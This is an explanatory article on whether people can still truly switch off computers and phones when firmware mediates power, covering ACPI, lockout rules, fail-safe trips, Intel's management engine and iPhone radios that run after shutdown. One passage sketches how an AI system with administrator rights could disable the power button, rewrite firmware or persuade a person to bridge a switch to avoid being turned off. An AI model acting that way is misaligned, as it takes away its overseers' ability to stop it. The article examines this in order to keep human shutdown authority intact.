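# Whether humans can still switch machines off when firmware controls the power

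## How a power switch can cut power or only ask for it

The oldest kind of power switch, such as a wall switch, cuts power by pulling two metal contacts apart so that current cannot cross the gap. The power button on most computers, phones and servers instead sends a small electrical signal to a controller, where a program determines how the machine responds. Both kinds usually turn the machine off, so most people never need to know the difference. But if the program is faulty, or if someone or something other than the owner controls it, pressing the button may not turn the machine off.

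A *power cut* leaves no way for current to flow, as when someone opens a contact, pulls a plug or removes a battery. A *shutdown request* is a signal asking a controller or program to turn the machine off, and it works only if the receiver acts on it. US workplace law makes much the same distinction. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), a rule first issued in 1989, requires employers to isolate a machine from its energy before anyone services it, if an unexpected start could hurt someone. The isolating device must be mechanical and physically block the energy. A hand-operated circuit breaker qualifies, but the rule expressly excludes push buttons and selector switches.

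### One press, from button to power supply

Desktop computers handle the power button according to a standard called ACPI, the Advanced Configuration and Power Interface. Pressing the button lowers the voltage on a signal line. In the Core Series 3 processors that Intel (2026) describes, a filter ignores anything shorter than 16 milliseconds, so electrical noise does not count as a press. A longer press sets a status bit, a single binary digit that records the press. According to the *ACPI Hardware Specification* from the UEFI Forum, the industry body that maintains the standard, the press interrupts the operating system only if a second bit, the enable bit, is also set. Software can set or clear the enable bit.

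The operating system then checks how its owner has set it to respond to a press. On OpenBSD, a free operating system, a setting of 1 shuts the machine down, 2 suspends it, and 0 does nothing. If the setting calls for a shutdown, the system closes programs and files, writes the code for "off" into a control register and sets one more bit to start the transition. The processor still has power until the motherboard responds by releasing PS_ON#, a line to the power supply. Intel's *ATX Power Supply Design Guide* specifies that the supply delivers its main outputs while the motherboard holds this line low, and stops delivering them when the line goes high or is disconnected.

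Software runs at several points along this route. Some of it is the operating system, and the rest is *firmware*, which is stored in a device's own chips and runs beneath or beside the operating system. Firmware starts the machine and configures the chips that monitor the button. ACPI also lets a manufacturer put the button behind an embedded controller, a small separate processor with its own program, and supply the code that passes each press on to the operating system. In a *forced off*, a long press (about four seconds on a personal computer) or a hardware signal turns the machine off without going through the operating system, though part of the machine stays powered.

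The live part runs on *standby power*, a small supply that stays on while the machine is "off" so it can respond to a button, a timer or a network message. In a desktop computer, this is a 5-volt output that stays active whenever mains power reaches the power supply, according to Intel's *Balanced Technology Extended (BTX) Interface* (2018). It feeds the power-button circuit, sensors that detect someone opening the case, and *remote wake*, which turns the machine on through a network or radio message. ACPI therefore distinguishes "soft off", the state after an ordinary shutdown, from "mechanical off", the state with the plug out, when consumption falls almost to zero and only the clock runs, on its own battery. OSHA's rule counts equipment as energized if it is connected to an energy source or holds stored energy, so a computer that is shut down but still plugged in is energized.

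### Why designers gave up the hard switch

One reason to use a soft button is to protect data. A wall switch cuts power without warning, which can damage a file that a program is still saving. A soft button sends the operating system a request to shut down, which gives it time to finish saving the file.

Energy saving took the change further. Intel, Microsoft, Toshiba, HP and Phoenix developed ACPI together in the mid-1990s, according to the UEFI Forum's *Overview*. Until then, operating systems had mostly relied on the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC, to manage power. The UEFI Forum's *Introduction* to the standard explains that firmware had little information about what users and applications were doing, so it could not choose well which parts to put to sleep. The operating system could gather all of that information in one place. The *Introduction* gives the example of a telephone-answering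 program, which notifies the operating system that it must be able to wake and take a call within one second. When the user presses the "off" button, the computer enters the deepest sleep that still meets this need, so it stays partly awake. The standard presents this as the system working well.

Remote repair is another reason to keep part of a machine powered after it is turned off. With standby power and a network connection, an administrator can start a machine that an employee shut down for the night, install a fix and turn it off again without visiting the building. Similarly, if a small radio circuit in a stolen phone stays powered after the thief turns the phone off, the owner may still be able to locate it.

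A machine can have both a soft button for daily use and a mechanical one for emergencies. The ACPI specification allows for this, since it describes the forced off as useful on machines that lack a mechanical off button. The soft button exists to allow an orderly shutdown, but that didn't require removing the hard switch. Cost, size and convenience seem likelier reasons why so many machines have only a soft button.

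### When a program opens the contacts

Some equipment falls between the two kinds of switch, because a program controls it and physical contacts open to cut the power. In 2006 Rockwell Automation asked OSHA about one such system, its ElectroGuard, which locks out a machine at the point where energy enters it but is operated from a remote station through control circuits. The company cited three industry standards that the product met, but OSHA (2007) answered that the ElectroGuard was not an isolating device.

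Later that year, the chewing-gum maker Wrigley asked the agency about a harder case. Wrigley used a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, to open all the ungrounded supply conductors through two contactors (heavy electrically operated switches) wired in series, so that if one stuck, the other would still break the circuit. The contactors do cut the power, but OSHA (2008) still presumed the arrangement ineffective, citing component failure, program errors, magnetic interference, electrical surges and improper use or maintenance. In both letters, OSHA said such systems could be acceptable during minor, routine servicing, and in the second it said the employer must first show by a hazard analysis that workers are protected.

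The agency may be about to relax this position. OSHA's *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2019) asked for evidence on control-circuit devices, and Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency planned to propose a new rule by November, probably one covering computer-based controls. The Labor Department argues that these devices may have become safer. That could well be true of accidents, which the rule exists to prevent, but a controller that almost never fails by accident can still carry out commands from the wrong person, and reliability data would not measure that risk.

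### Two ways to wire a trip

A trip is a mechanism that opens a circuit breaker on command, and engineers can wire one in two ways. In *energize-to-trip* wiring, the control line normally carries no voltage. Pressing the button applies a voltage, which drives a shunt release that opens the breaker. In *de-energize-to-trip* wiring, the line normally carries a voltage, which holds the breaker closed through an undervoltage release. Pressing the button cuts that voltage, and the breaker opens.

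Suppose someone drills through the control wire. With the shunt release, the machine keeps running and the button no longer works. Unless another circuit monitors the wire, nobody finds out until they press the button. With the undervoltage release, the machine stops at once. According to *What is the difference between a shunt and undervoltage trip* (2025), by the electrical equipment maker Clipsal, the release opens the breaker when its supply drops below 35% of the rated voltage, whether the cause is the button, a power failure or bad wiring. This kind of circuit is called a *fail-safe trip*. Los Alamos National Laboratory defines a system as fail-safe if it reaches a safe state and stays there when a part loses the energy that activates it.

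In a desktop computer, the power button has to pull its line low to register a press, so if the button's wire breaks, the computer should keep running but the button won't work. The power supply keeps delivering power only while the PS_ON# line is held low, so a broken wire there turns the computer off.

In plants that handle dangerous processes, designing the system to go to its safe state when power fails is "far and away the most common approach", according to the safety consultancy Kenexis. But DigiKey's *Introduction to the Shunt Trip Circuit Breaker* says circuit breakers that trip when they lose a signal are rare, probably because holding a spring-loaded mechanism all day takes power. MTE Corporation's *Emergency Power-Off Circuits* (2022) says the kind that needs a voltage to trip is traditional for emergency power off, the control that disconnects a whole computer room, but calls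 the fail-safe kind much safer.

The drawback of the fail-safe version is that a brief dip in the control voltage can stop a healthy machine. Schneider Electric's *NS Voltage Trip Releases* recommends the undervoltage release for fail-safe emergency stops, and also describes a delay unit that ignores dips shorter than 200 milliseconds. Kenexis accepts the opposite wiring where an unwanted stop would itself be dangerous or would damage equipment. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* adds that some protective actions need power to happen at all, so they require the opposite wiring. Fail-safe wiring also doesn't catch every fault. The textbook All About Circuits describes an alarm that sounds when its sensor wire breaks, and points out that a break in the separate wire feeding the alarm would still go unnoticed.

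### Four questions about any off switch

A person has physical shutdown authority over a machine to the extent that these questions have good answers:

1. Can a person on the spot stop the machine without its software?
2. Does it stay off?
3. Can the person tell?
4. Who else can turn it on or off?

OSHA's procedure for servicing machinery covers nearly the same steps, though its purpose is to protect workers from injury and death. The worker shuts the machine down in an orderly way, operates the isolating device and puts a lock on it. The worker then releases or restrains any *stored energy*, which for computing equipment means energy in batteries, capacitors or fuel that keeps it running after the outside supply is cut. Finally, before touching anything, the worker verifies that the machine has no power.

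On the second question, the lock does better than a computer's soft off, which a network message can undo. Where a lock will not fit, the rule allows a warning tag but requires workers to be taught that tags restrain nothing and "may evoke a false sense of security". An "off" message on a screen has the same weakness. So does a dark screen, because a sleeping computer can look identical to one that is off.

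The rule is strict about who may turn things back on. Only the worker who applied a lock may remove it. If that worker is absent, the employer may remove it, but must first check that the worker has left the site, make every reasonable effort to contact them, and make sure they know the lock is gone before they start work there again. The rule exempts ordinary plug-in equipment when unplugging it removes the danger and the person doing the work has exclusive control of the plug. Who should be able to turn a machine off is less clear, because giving more people that ability makes it more likely that someone will manage to stop the machine in an emergency, but also makes it easier to stop by mistake or out of malice.

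### What the switch has to withstand

How good the answers need to be depends on what might prevent a shutdown. The mildest threat is an accidental fault, such as a broken wire, a hung program or an overheated chip. Intel's processor has a special shutdown procedure for overheating, because an ordinary shutdown relies on components exchanging signals, and a very hot component may no longer work properly. The processor skips those exchanges and signals for power to be removed within a microsecond. Fail-safe wiring is similarly designed to allow for a fault in the part that should send the stop signal.

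Fail-safe wiring only partly protects against a human intruder, who acts on purpose. Cutting the wire no longer disables the button, but bridging the button's contacts with a short piece of wire does, because the release then stays energized even when someone presses the button. An intruder who wants the machine off can cut the wire. Someone who breaks in over the network cannot touch the wire, but may be able to use remote wake or change what the button does.

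The third threat is an AI system acting through software it can reach. Experiments can test whether AI systems would resist being switched off, but what they could do about it depends on the machine. An AI system with administrator rights on an OpenBSD computer could change the power button's setting to 0, so that pressing the button would do nothing. If it could also rewrite firmware, it might reach parts of the machine that the operating system does not control. It could not override a wall switch that breaks the circuit mechanically, unless it persuaded a person to bridge the contacts.

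## The power button on a personal computer

Until the mid-1990s, the power switch on a personal computer disconnected it from the mains. IBM put a large red one on the side of its first PC in 1981, and makers of later copies often ran a mains cable to a switch on the front of the case. Switching off stopped the whole machine, except for a battery-powered clock in the models that had one. *Power Management*, a manual for the CX3 terminal, still gives "the movement of a large red switch" as its example of mechanical off. It adds that some governments require this kind of switch, and that turning it off makes the machine safe to repair.

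Intel developed ATX, a standard for motherboards and power supplies, in 1995. According to Hackaday's *Intel’s ATX12VO Standard*, ATX replaced designs that manufacturers had copied from IBM's AT computer. It also introduced soft power-on through PS_ON#, the line the motherboard uses to turn the power supply on and off. The soft-power signals were optional until ATX version 2.0 made them compulsory.

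The motherboard circuits that pull PS_ON# low have to work while the main outputs are still off, so they run on the 5-volt standby output, which PS_ON# does not affect. Version 0.9 of Intel's design guide for ATX supplies requires the standby output to supply at least 720 milliamps, or 3.6 watts. It recommends that manufacturers also offer models that supply 1 and 1.5 amps, because demand for standby power was growing.

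Many desktop power supplies still have a hard switch, a rocker beside the mains socket that cuts all power, including standby power, but it is at the back of the machine and few people use it day to day. A builder could also fit a switch in the PS_ON# wire. Disconnecting that wire turns off the main outputs, and Intel's guide requires the supply to tolerate the bouncing contacts of a mechanical switch. Such a switch would turn off the processor and disks whatever the motherboard's firmware does, although standby power would remain.

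### A short press

On the Core Series 3 processors that Intel documented in May 2026, a press of the power button must last at least 18 milliseconds to guarantee detection. If the computer is on, three configuration bits determine whether the processor interrupts the operating system, interrupts the firmware, or only records the press. Intel notes that "Software typically initiates a Sleep state", and it counts soft off as one of the sleep states.

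An HP desktop manual, *Power and Signal Distribution*, describes a power button whose effect depends on whether ACPI is enabled. If ACPI is disabled, pressing the button makes the control logic release PS_ON# directly, and the computer turns off. If ACPI is enabled, pressing it sets a status bit, generates an interrupt and starts a four-second counter. The UEFI Forum explains that an operating system that supports ACPI switches the hardware into ACPI mode during startup, so on this HP desktop the operating system changes the button from a direct control into a request.

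Software can accidentally fail to carry out a shutdown request. After a Windows security update in January 2026, some computers restarted when users tried to shut them down or hibernate them, according to Engadget's *Microsoft issues emergency fix after a security update left some Windows 11 devices unable to shut down* (2026). The fault affected machines with Secure Launch, which protects a computer against firmware attacks during startup. Microsoft issued an emergency fix, but by 30 January it had acknowledged that more machines had the problem, according to Neowin's *Microsoft confirms more Windows PCs cannot shut down after recent updates* (2026). Microsoft listed the Windows 10 fault as resolved on 10 February, four weeks after the update that caused it. Holding down the power button should still have turned the computers off, because a forced shutdown does not involve Windows.

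### Holding the button down

If someone holds the button for four seconds, Intel's processor forces the machine into soft off "regardless of present state", even if the signal that confirms good power to the board is absent. Four seconds is the default, but the BIOS can set the time anywhere from 4 to 14 seconds. The processor may then take up to about 1.3 seconds to begin turning off. Intel advises using the long press only when the system has locked up.

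The wait can also be longer just after a computer has gone to sleep or shut down, when it may briefly be unable to start again. Someone who presses the button then sees nothing happen and may keep holding it. If a four-second hold were enough, they would force off the machine they were trying to turn on, so Intel extends the hold time to 9 or 10 seconds during this period.

Intel's *ACPI*, part of the specification for the NUC 12 small desktop, lists a "Fail safe power-off" for presses of more than six seconds. The button is not fail-safe in the sense engineers use for trips, because a long press does nothing if the button's wire has broken. The UEFI Forum's specification allows manufacturers to include this long-press override as a back-up for when the operating system can no longer respond to the button.

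### Can firmware block the long press?

Intel's wording suggests that the circuit for a forced power-off works without firmware. The datasheet says the power-off has "No dependence on processor or any other subsystem", and the only clock it needs is the slow one that keeps the time of day. In *what happened when power button is pressed and a machine begins to shutdown?*, a 2011 thread on the mailing list of the open-source firmware project coreboot, someone asked whether hardware handles the override completely, and a project member answered that it does. The answer concerned the chipsets of the time.

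In the datasheet for the 2026 processor, Intel attributes the extra 1.3 seconds to "internal processor latency" but doesn't explain what happens during that time. A simple counter would hardly need that long. The delay might come from a small controller running its own program, or from circuits that take time to leave a low-power state.

Intel's *Sleep States* describes a desktop chipset in which power-management firmware checks the conditions for entering Deep Sx, a group of states that use even less power than ordinary hibernation or soft off. If the owner has enabled the soft-off version, the chipset enters it after a forced off, according to Intel's *PCH and System Power States*. Firmware on that chipset is therefore involved in what happens after a forced off, but Intel does not say whether it also helps detect the long press.

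On many laptops, the power button depends more obviously on firmware because it is not wired to the processor. Intel's *Power Sequencing* describes sample firmware for an embedded controller that is connected to the button. This firmware generates a "debounced or delayed" signal for the main chipset.

Google's Chromebooks show how much that program can change. Chrome OS needs more than four seconds to pass through its lock and logout screens, so ChromiumOS (2013), the code for the controller, stretches the hold time to eight seconds:

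1. When the user presses the button, the controller sends the chipset a pulse of 32 milliseconds, enough to register as a short press.
2. It then signals that the button is up for the rest of the first four seconds, though the user is still holding it.
3. If the user is still holding the button after that, the controller signals a press again, and the chipset starts its own four-second count.

The purpose is harmless, but the chipset can only detect presses that the controller passes on. If the controller's program hung or an attacker replaced it, the chipset might never detect a long press, even if its own timer was reliable. The code also refers to a keyboard combination that resets the machine, which may help when a program hangs.

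Some manufacturers let the owner disable the override. A manual for HP's Z-series workstations lists the settings as disabled, 4 seconds (the default), 15 seconds or 30 seconds. The longer times fall outside the range Intel gives for its 2026 processor, so HP probably implements them in another chip. An HP guide for the mt31 lists "Disable", 4 seconds and 15 seconds for desktops.

Software may be able to change the setting. The *PC Commercial BIOS (UEFI) Setup Administration Guide* (HP, 2025) mentions that HP's firmware settings have names in WMI, the interface through which Windows management programs read and change a computer's configuration. A program with administrator rights, and the firmware password if there is one, could therefore probably disable the long press before anyone needed it. On a desktop with the default setting and a button wired straight to the chipset, a long press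 will very likely work even if the operating system is hung or hostile. On a laptop, whether it works also depends on the embedded controller.

### Overheating

Intel's overheating shutdown starts with a signal called THERMTRIP#. The shutdown acts within a microsecond and does not wait for replies from components, which may be too hot to respond. The processor ignores pulses on this line shorter than 25 nanoseconds so that electrical noise does not shut down the system. The power button's noise filter alone lasts 16 milliseconds.

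The difference in speed makes sense because the four-second wait gives a person who pressed the button by mistake time to let go, while the same wait could destroy an overheating chip. But THERMTRIP# ends in the same soft off as a long press, so the machine still has standby power afterwards. Under Intel's rules for what may restart it, a network message could turn on a computer that had just shut down because it overheated.

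### Soft off and mechanical off

ACPI gives each power state a code. S0 is the working state. In S4, or hibernation, the computer has saved its session to disk and powers only the circuits that can wake it. S5 is soft off, which saves no session, and G3 is mechanical off. By Intel's definition, a computer enters G3 when someone removes its batteries or turns off a mechanical switch, or when the supply becomes too weak to power the wake circuits.

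Intel's datasheet states that no software mechanism can enter G3. This is because a program can at most have the motherboard release PS_ON#, which leaves the power supply's standby output on. Software outside the computer, for example in a networked wall socket, could cut that remaining power, but the same software could then restore it.

Intel says no wake event is possible in G3, because the system has no power to respond to one. Nobody on the network can start an unplugged desktop computer, and neither can a program inside it. In S5, the owner has to rely on settings to keep the computer off.

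### What can turn it back on

A forced off leaves fewer ways to start the computer than an ordinary shutdown does, but it does not close all of them. For its 2026 processor, Intel gives these rules:

| What can start the computer | After an ordinary shutdown | After a forced off |
|---|---|---|
| Power button | Yes | Yes |
| Network controller's wake signal | Yes | Yes |
| Management engine | Yes | Yes |
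| Clock alarm | Yes, if enabled | No |
| PCI Express expansion card | Yes, if enabled | No |

Wake-on-LAN is the usual way to start a computer over a wired network. The network chip stays on standby power and checks incoming traffic for a "magic packet", which contains six bytes of all ones followed by sixteen copies of the chip's hardware address. When one arrives, the chip signals the motherboard to start the computer. In its basic form, the packet carries no password, so anyone who knows the address and can get a packet onto the local network can turn the computer on.

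Wake-on-LAN, which lets a network message turn on a computer, works only if the network chip has power. Intel's *System Power Supplies, Planes, and Signals* describes a desktop chipset on which the BIOS can keep the network chip powered after a shutdown. The management engine, a small separate processor in Intel's chips, can also do this, on either battery or mains power. Turning off Wake-on-LAN in the operating system therefore doesn't guarantee that the network chip is off.

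An office can use the clock alarm to start its computers before staff arrive. HP's guide lists a "Scheduled Power-On" menu, and Lenovo's *Enable or disable the automatic power-on feature* explains how to set a similar option. Intel's NUC 12 can also start from soft off in response to Wi-Fi, a USB device or a signal through its HDMI cable. The HDMI signal, which a television can send, imitates a press of the power button.

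Chromebooks also use imitation presses. In the ChromiumOS code, the controller sends the chipset a power-button pulse to start the machine when someone opens the lid. The power button is always enabled for starting the computer, so any chip that can imitate a press can also turn it on.

### When mains power returns

Unplugging a desktop computer stops it, but it may start by itself when someone plugs it back in, depending on a bit called AFTERG3_EN. If the bit is 1, the computer waits in soft off when power returns. If it is 0, the computer starts up, and Intel applies this even to a machine that was already in soft off when the power failed.

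Automatic restart lets a computer that controls a shop's tills or an unattended weather station start working again after a power failure without anyone having to visit it. But if someone opens a circuit breaker to stop a room full of such computers, closing it again may start them all.

Manufacturers often offer a third choice. Lenovo's *ACPI Configuration*, apparently for a server, lists "Power Off", "Power On" and "Last State", which is the default. Firmware can presumably provide the third option on an Intel chip by changing the bit each time the computer turns on or off. If a person unplugs a running computer set to "Last State", it starts again when power returns. If they shut it down first, it should stay off.

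Even a computer set to stay off can start after a power cut. On the desktop chipset described in Intel's *Sleep States*, three things can start the computer: the power button, the clock alarm, and any wake setting that survived the loss of power. The clock's battery preserves the alarm setting. If someone sets an alarm for Monday morning, unplugs the computer on Friday and plugs it back in on Sunday, it could start on Monday without anyone touching it.

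A computer has to stay disconnected from power for as long as it needs to stay off. OSHA's rule for industrial machinery requires a lock on the isolating device so that nobody restores the power early. Most people who unplug a computer leave the plug on the floor, where a cleaner or colleague may plug it back in.

### The management engine

Intel calls the separate processor its Converged Security and Management Engine. The engine runs its own firmware, so it can work while Windows is hung or the main processor is off, provided it has standby power. Intel lists the engine among the things that can shut the computer down, and it can also start a forced power-off itself. The engine can wake the computer too. Its wake signal is always enabled and, according to the PDF edition of Intel's datasheet, works from every sleep state, "including Catastrophic S5 conditions".

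On many business computers, the engine also runs Active Management Technology (AMT), Intel's system for remote management. With AMT, an administrator can turn a computer on or off over the network, see its screen, type on its keyboard and start it from a disk image stored elsewhere. The administrator can therefore repair a machine whose operating system will not start. Servers have a separate management controller for similar work.

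In May 2017 Intel disclosed that an attacker could use these remote functions on many business computers without knowing the password. The flaw affected firmware versions released over several years, on machines with remote management set up. An attacker who could reach such a machine over the network could turn it on or off and take control of it while Windows was not running. Intel prepared a fix, but computer makers had to adapt it for their own models, and some older machines probably never received it.

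Holding down the power button would not have kept an attacker out, because the attacker could have turned the computer on again. Unplugging the computer would have worked. Owners can usually disable Intel's Active Management Technology (AMT) in the firmware settings, but they can't disable the Management Engine it runs on, which Intel-based computers need in order to start.

Owners can trust that their computer will stay off only if they trust a second computer inside it, Intel's Management Engine, which most do not know about. The flaw did not let attackers keep a computer running once its power was disconnected, and nothing suggests that Intel built the engine to resist being turned off.

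### A dark screen

It can also be hard to tell which state a computer is in. Intel notes that hibernation "Externally appears same as S5", the soft-off state. In both, the screen is dark, the fans have stopped and only the standby circuits have power. The difference has mattered more since Windows 8 introduced *fast startup* in 2012. When a user chooses "Shut down" with this feature on, Windows closes their programs but saves the core of the operating system, including its device drivers, to disk. At the next start, it loads that saved copy instead of a fresh one. A driver fault can therefore persist through a shutdown, which is why support staff often tell people to choose "Restart" instead.

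Intel warns that fast startup on the NUC 12 prevents network and USB devices from starting the computer from S5. An administrator who wants to use Wake-on-LAN may have to turn fast startup off.

In Modern Standby, the computer does not turn off at all. Microsoft introduced an early version, called Connected Standby, in Windows 8. The screen goes dark and the processor is idle most of the time, but Windows remains in the working state and can wake briefly to collect email or install updates. If a laptop is set to sleep when its owner presses the power button, a short press may only put it into Modern Standby.

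The older kind of sleep, S3, kept power to the memory but stopped the processor, so no program could run. The desktop chipset in Intel's *Sleep States* supports S3, but the 2026 processor's datasheet lists only S4 and S5 as sleep states, alongside low-power idle states within S0. UEFI Forum's *Waking and Sleeping* also separates sleep from idle states. ACPI assumes that no code runs while a computer sleeps, and it classifies a computer with a dark screen and a slowed processor as working.

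A laptop's owner cannot tell from a dark screen whether the machine is off, hibernating or running. They can force it off by holding down the power button, provided the embedded controller passes the signal on. Unplugging the laptop does not turn it off, because it switches to battery power. Laptop batteries used to be removable by hand, but many manufacturers now fix them inside the case, so the owner needs a screwdriver to reach and disconnect the battery.

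## Phones with sealed batteries and separate radio processors

Most mobile phones sold before about 2010 had a back cover and battery that the owner could remove by hand. Removing the battery cut the power whatever software the phone was running, and the phone stayed off until someone put the battery back. An owner holding the battery could be sure that nobody could turn the phone on remotely.

Apple sealed the battery inside the first iPhone in 2007, and most other makers did the same over the next decade. A sealed case is easier to make thin and watertight, and it leaves room for a bigger battery because the battery no longer needs its own hard shell. A few phones, such as Samsung's XCover models for outdoor work, still let the owner remove the battery.

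In a phone with a sealed battery, a power management unit turns the phone off. This chip can switch other chips on and off individually, so a radio chip can stay on while the screen and main processor are off. *Evil Never Sleeps* (Classen, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022), a security study from the Technical University of Darmstadt, reports that an iPhone's buttons also connect to this unit, so pressing them can start or reset the phone from any state. The arrangement resembles standby power in a desktop computer, except that the owner cannot cut the power by unplugging the phone.

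### The radio's own computer

A phone also contains a second computer, the *baseband processor*, which runs the cellular radio. It has its own firmware, which the chip's maker writes and usually keeps secret. A separate processor helps because the radio has to follow the network's timing very precisely, which is hard for a processor that is also running apps. The baseband can also wait for calls while the main processor sleeps, and wake it when one arrives.

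The baseband regularly exchanges messages with nearby cell towers so that calls can reach the phone. These messages let the network operator work out roughly where the phone is. This can be fatal for a journalist in a war zone, though it matters little to most people.

When a user turns on airplane mode, the operating system sends a command to turn off the radio to the baseband, the phone's separate radio processor, and the baseband's firmware has to carry it out. The operating system also displays the airplane icon, so the icon doesn't prove that the radio is off. Malware that controls the operating system could display the icon without sending the command, and faulty or altered baseband firmware could ignore the command.

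In 2016, the hardware engineer Andrew Huang and Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor who exposed mass surveillance in 2013, called airplane mode a "soft switch" in *Against the Law* because the graphics on the screen have "no essential correlation with the hardware state". Even when airplane mode worked properly, it left GPS active on iPhones from iOS 8.2 onward. A GPS chip only receives signals, so it doesn't reveal the phone's position by itself, but malware could store the positions and send them once the user turned the radios back on. Changing the SIM card doesn't prevent tracking either, because the phone's own identification number stays the same.

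### Measuring the radio from outside

Huang and Snowden assumed that a determined government would get into a reporter's phone sooner or later, so they proposed monitoring the phone's radios rather than trying to make the phone more secure. Their "introspection engine" would be a separate small computer inside a battery case, wired to test points on the phone's circuit board. It would sound an alarm if a radio became active when the reporter expected it to be off. It would have its own processor, software and screen, so malware on the phone could not easily change what it reported.

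Huang and Snowden worked on the iPhone 6, using repair manuals from Shenzhen's electronics markets. Two sets of signal lines in the phone carry settings to the parts of its cellular radio. They found constant traffic on these lines when the radio was on and none in airplane mode. A cellular radio has to keep adjusting its antenna, amplifier and frequency band, so they expected even a silent search for towers to cause some traffic. They offered this as a hypothesis and had not tested it against malware.

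Huang and Snowden described two ways around the monitor. An attacker might fix the radio's settings in advance and turn the phone into a simple beacon, which would need no further traffic for the monitor to detect. But ordinary cell towers would not recognize the signal, so the attacker would need modified towers and probably the cooperation of chip makers and network operators. Apple could also issue an update that put meaningless traffic on the monitored lines, which would cause false alarms. Huang and Snowden thought closer analysis of the traffic could deal with both methods.

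They had rejected several simpler methods:

- A radio receiver outside the phone detects only transmissions, so it would miss malware that records positions to send later. Nearby cell towers could also set it off, and a user who gets many false alarms learns to ignore them.
- A jammer could drown out GPS, but its own signal could lead an enemy to the reporter, who would also lose the protection when its battery ran out.
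- Disconnecting the antenna did not work well enough. When they replaced the Wi-Fi antenna with a resistor, the phone could still detect Wi-Fi base stations in the same room.

They had more success with the Wi-Fi chip's reset line. When they held it at a low voltage from before the phone started, Wi-Fi would not turn on, Bluetooth failed too, and GPS lost its antenna, while the rest of the phone worked normally. They thought no firmware update could get around the Wi-Fi reset, but they were less sure about Bluetooth and GPS, which may have failed only because their firmware was written for Wi-Fi to start first.

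If a wire in a monitor like this breaks, the monitor detects no traffic, which looks the same as a silent radio. Energize-to-trip wiring has a similar weakness. Huang and Snowden proposed that the reporter test the monitor in a safe place by briefly turning airplane mode off. Every radio should then show traffic, and if one doesn't, the monitor is faulty. They also suggested a "kill switch" that would disconnect the phone's power if a radio transmitted when it shouldn't.

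Huang and Snowden published a fuller design for their monitor in 2017. Extracts in Boing Boing's *In an engineering paper, bunnie Huang and Ed Snowden describe a malware-resistant* (2017) list its goals, which included open, inspectable components and a code base simple enough to audit. The monitor does not seem to have become a product that reporters could buy. Fitting it meant soldering wires under the SIM card holder, though they thought a technician could learn this in a day or two of practice on scrap boards. Since the iPhone 11, Apple has soldered two layers of circuit board together, and Classen and colleagues warn that separating the layers is now more likely to damage the phone.

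### Chips that run after shutdown

A reporter who does not trust airplane mode could turn the phone off. On the iPhone 6 that was a reasonable precaution, if the shutdown was genuine. But in 2021 Apple released iOS 15, which lets the owner of a recent iPhone locate it through the Find My network after someone has turned it off. Classen and colleagues took the software apart to learn how this works:

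1. During shutdown, iOS stops its own Bluetooth software and resets the Bluetooth chip.
2. It gives the chip 96 public encryption keys, one for each 15-minute period, and then ends communication with it.
3. The power management unit keeps the Bluetooth chip on while the main processor turns off.
4. The chip broadcasts the current key. If another Apple device with an internet connection picks it up, that device uses the key to encrypt its own approximate location and sends the result to Apple. Only the owner of the missing phone can decrypt it.

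The phone stops sending signals after 96 periods of 15 minutes, or 24 hours, even if its battery still has charge. When the phone shuts down because its battery is low, the signals last only a little over five hours. The shutdown screen didn't mention either limit, so an owner might expect to find a stolen phone for days.

Two other chips can stay on, one for near-field communication (NFC), which handles contactless payment, and one for ultra-wideband, a short-range radio that measures distance. If the user has set up a payment card, travel card or key for use without unlocking the phone, the NFC chip can run for up to five hours after a low-battery shutdown. It turns off when the user shuts the phone down. Newer digital car keys, which also use Bluetooth and ultra-wideband, still work after the battery runs low.

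There are good reasons for this design. A thief can no longer hide a stolen phone by turning it off, and from iOS 15.3 a person needs the passcode to disable Find My during shutdown. People whose phone batteries run out can still unlock their cars or pay for a train home. Car makers wanted ultra-wideband because thieves can relay the signals of older wireless keys over long distances, and a radio that measures distance makes this harder.

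The drawback is that "off" now depends on software in more places. Classen and colleagues found that the iPhone's Bluetooth chip did not check whether its firmware came from the manufacturer, and they got chips in an iPhone 12 and a 2020 iPhone SE to accept altered firmware. An attacker who already had deep control of a phone could use this to make it broadcast a second signal that only the attacker could trace, while the owner believed the phone was off. The altered chip could not serve as a hidden microphone, because sound passes through another processor that uses too much power to run while the phone appears to be off. The researchers reported the problem to Apple, which read the paper and had no comments.

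Apple could remove the Find My feature in an update, but not the wiring that lets the power management unit run a radio chip while the rest of the phone is off. Malware could still use that wiring. The Wi-Fi chip and the baseband also connect to the power management unit, and the researchers thought both could run by themselves, though Apple did not use them that way.

The owner could not easily check any of this, since nothing in iOS shows which chips ran while the phone was off. Find My sometimes failed to start after a shutdown, although the screen had said the phone would be findable. If the user turned off an iPhone 12 or 13 with a charging cable attached and unplugged it later, the phone turned itself back on a couple of hours afterwards. This was presumably a bug, as the researchers saw it only on phones with the new Find My feature.

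The study covered models only up to the iPhone 13, but later iPhones also remain findable after shutdown. Google introduced a similar feature with the Pixel 8, which its owner can locate when it is off or its battery is flat. Newer Bluetooth chips may well check their firmware, as the Apple Watch's chip did in 2022. That would block the attack with altered firmware, but the chip would still be on after shutdown. Malware that controlled the operating system might also still be able to give the chip false settings before shutdown.

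### A phone that only looks off

Malware can keep running without a special low-power mode if it makes the phone look off. In January 2022 the security firm ZecOps, which later became part of Jamf, demonstrated this with a technique called NoReboot. Jamf's *Persistence without “persistence”* (2022) describes how malware already in control of an iPhone could intercept a shutdown, blank the screen and suppress sounds and vibration. The phone kept running, and the researchers could use its camera and microphone over the internet. When the user turned the phone "on" again, it showed a convincing startup screen.

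An iPhone has no fan and usually stays cool, so a user can tell whether it is on from little except the screen. The battery would run down faster than it should, which might make an observant owner suspicious. At the time, nobody had found malware that used such a trick, according to The Record's *Threat actors can simulate iPhone reboots and keep iOS malware on a device*.

The researchers found no easy way to fake a *forced restart*, which the user triggers with a sequence of button presses. It works at a lower level than the operating system, much as the long press does on a desktop computer. They warned, however, that malware might trick a user into releasing the button too early. A forced restart also leaves the phone on, but much iPhone malware cannot survive a real restart. A user who forces one and then shuts the phone down in the usual way therefore has better reason to believe that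 it is off except for Find My.

### Switches, microphones and bags

Classen and colleagues recommended that Apple add a physical switch to disconnect the battery. They pointed out that Apple already does something similar on MacBooks, where closing the lid disconnects the microphone in hardware. Even malware that controls the operating system can't listen through the built-in microphone while the lid is closed, though this protects only the microphone.

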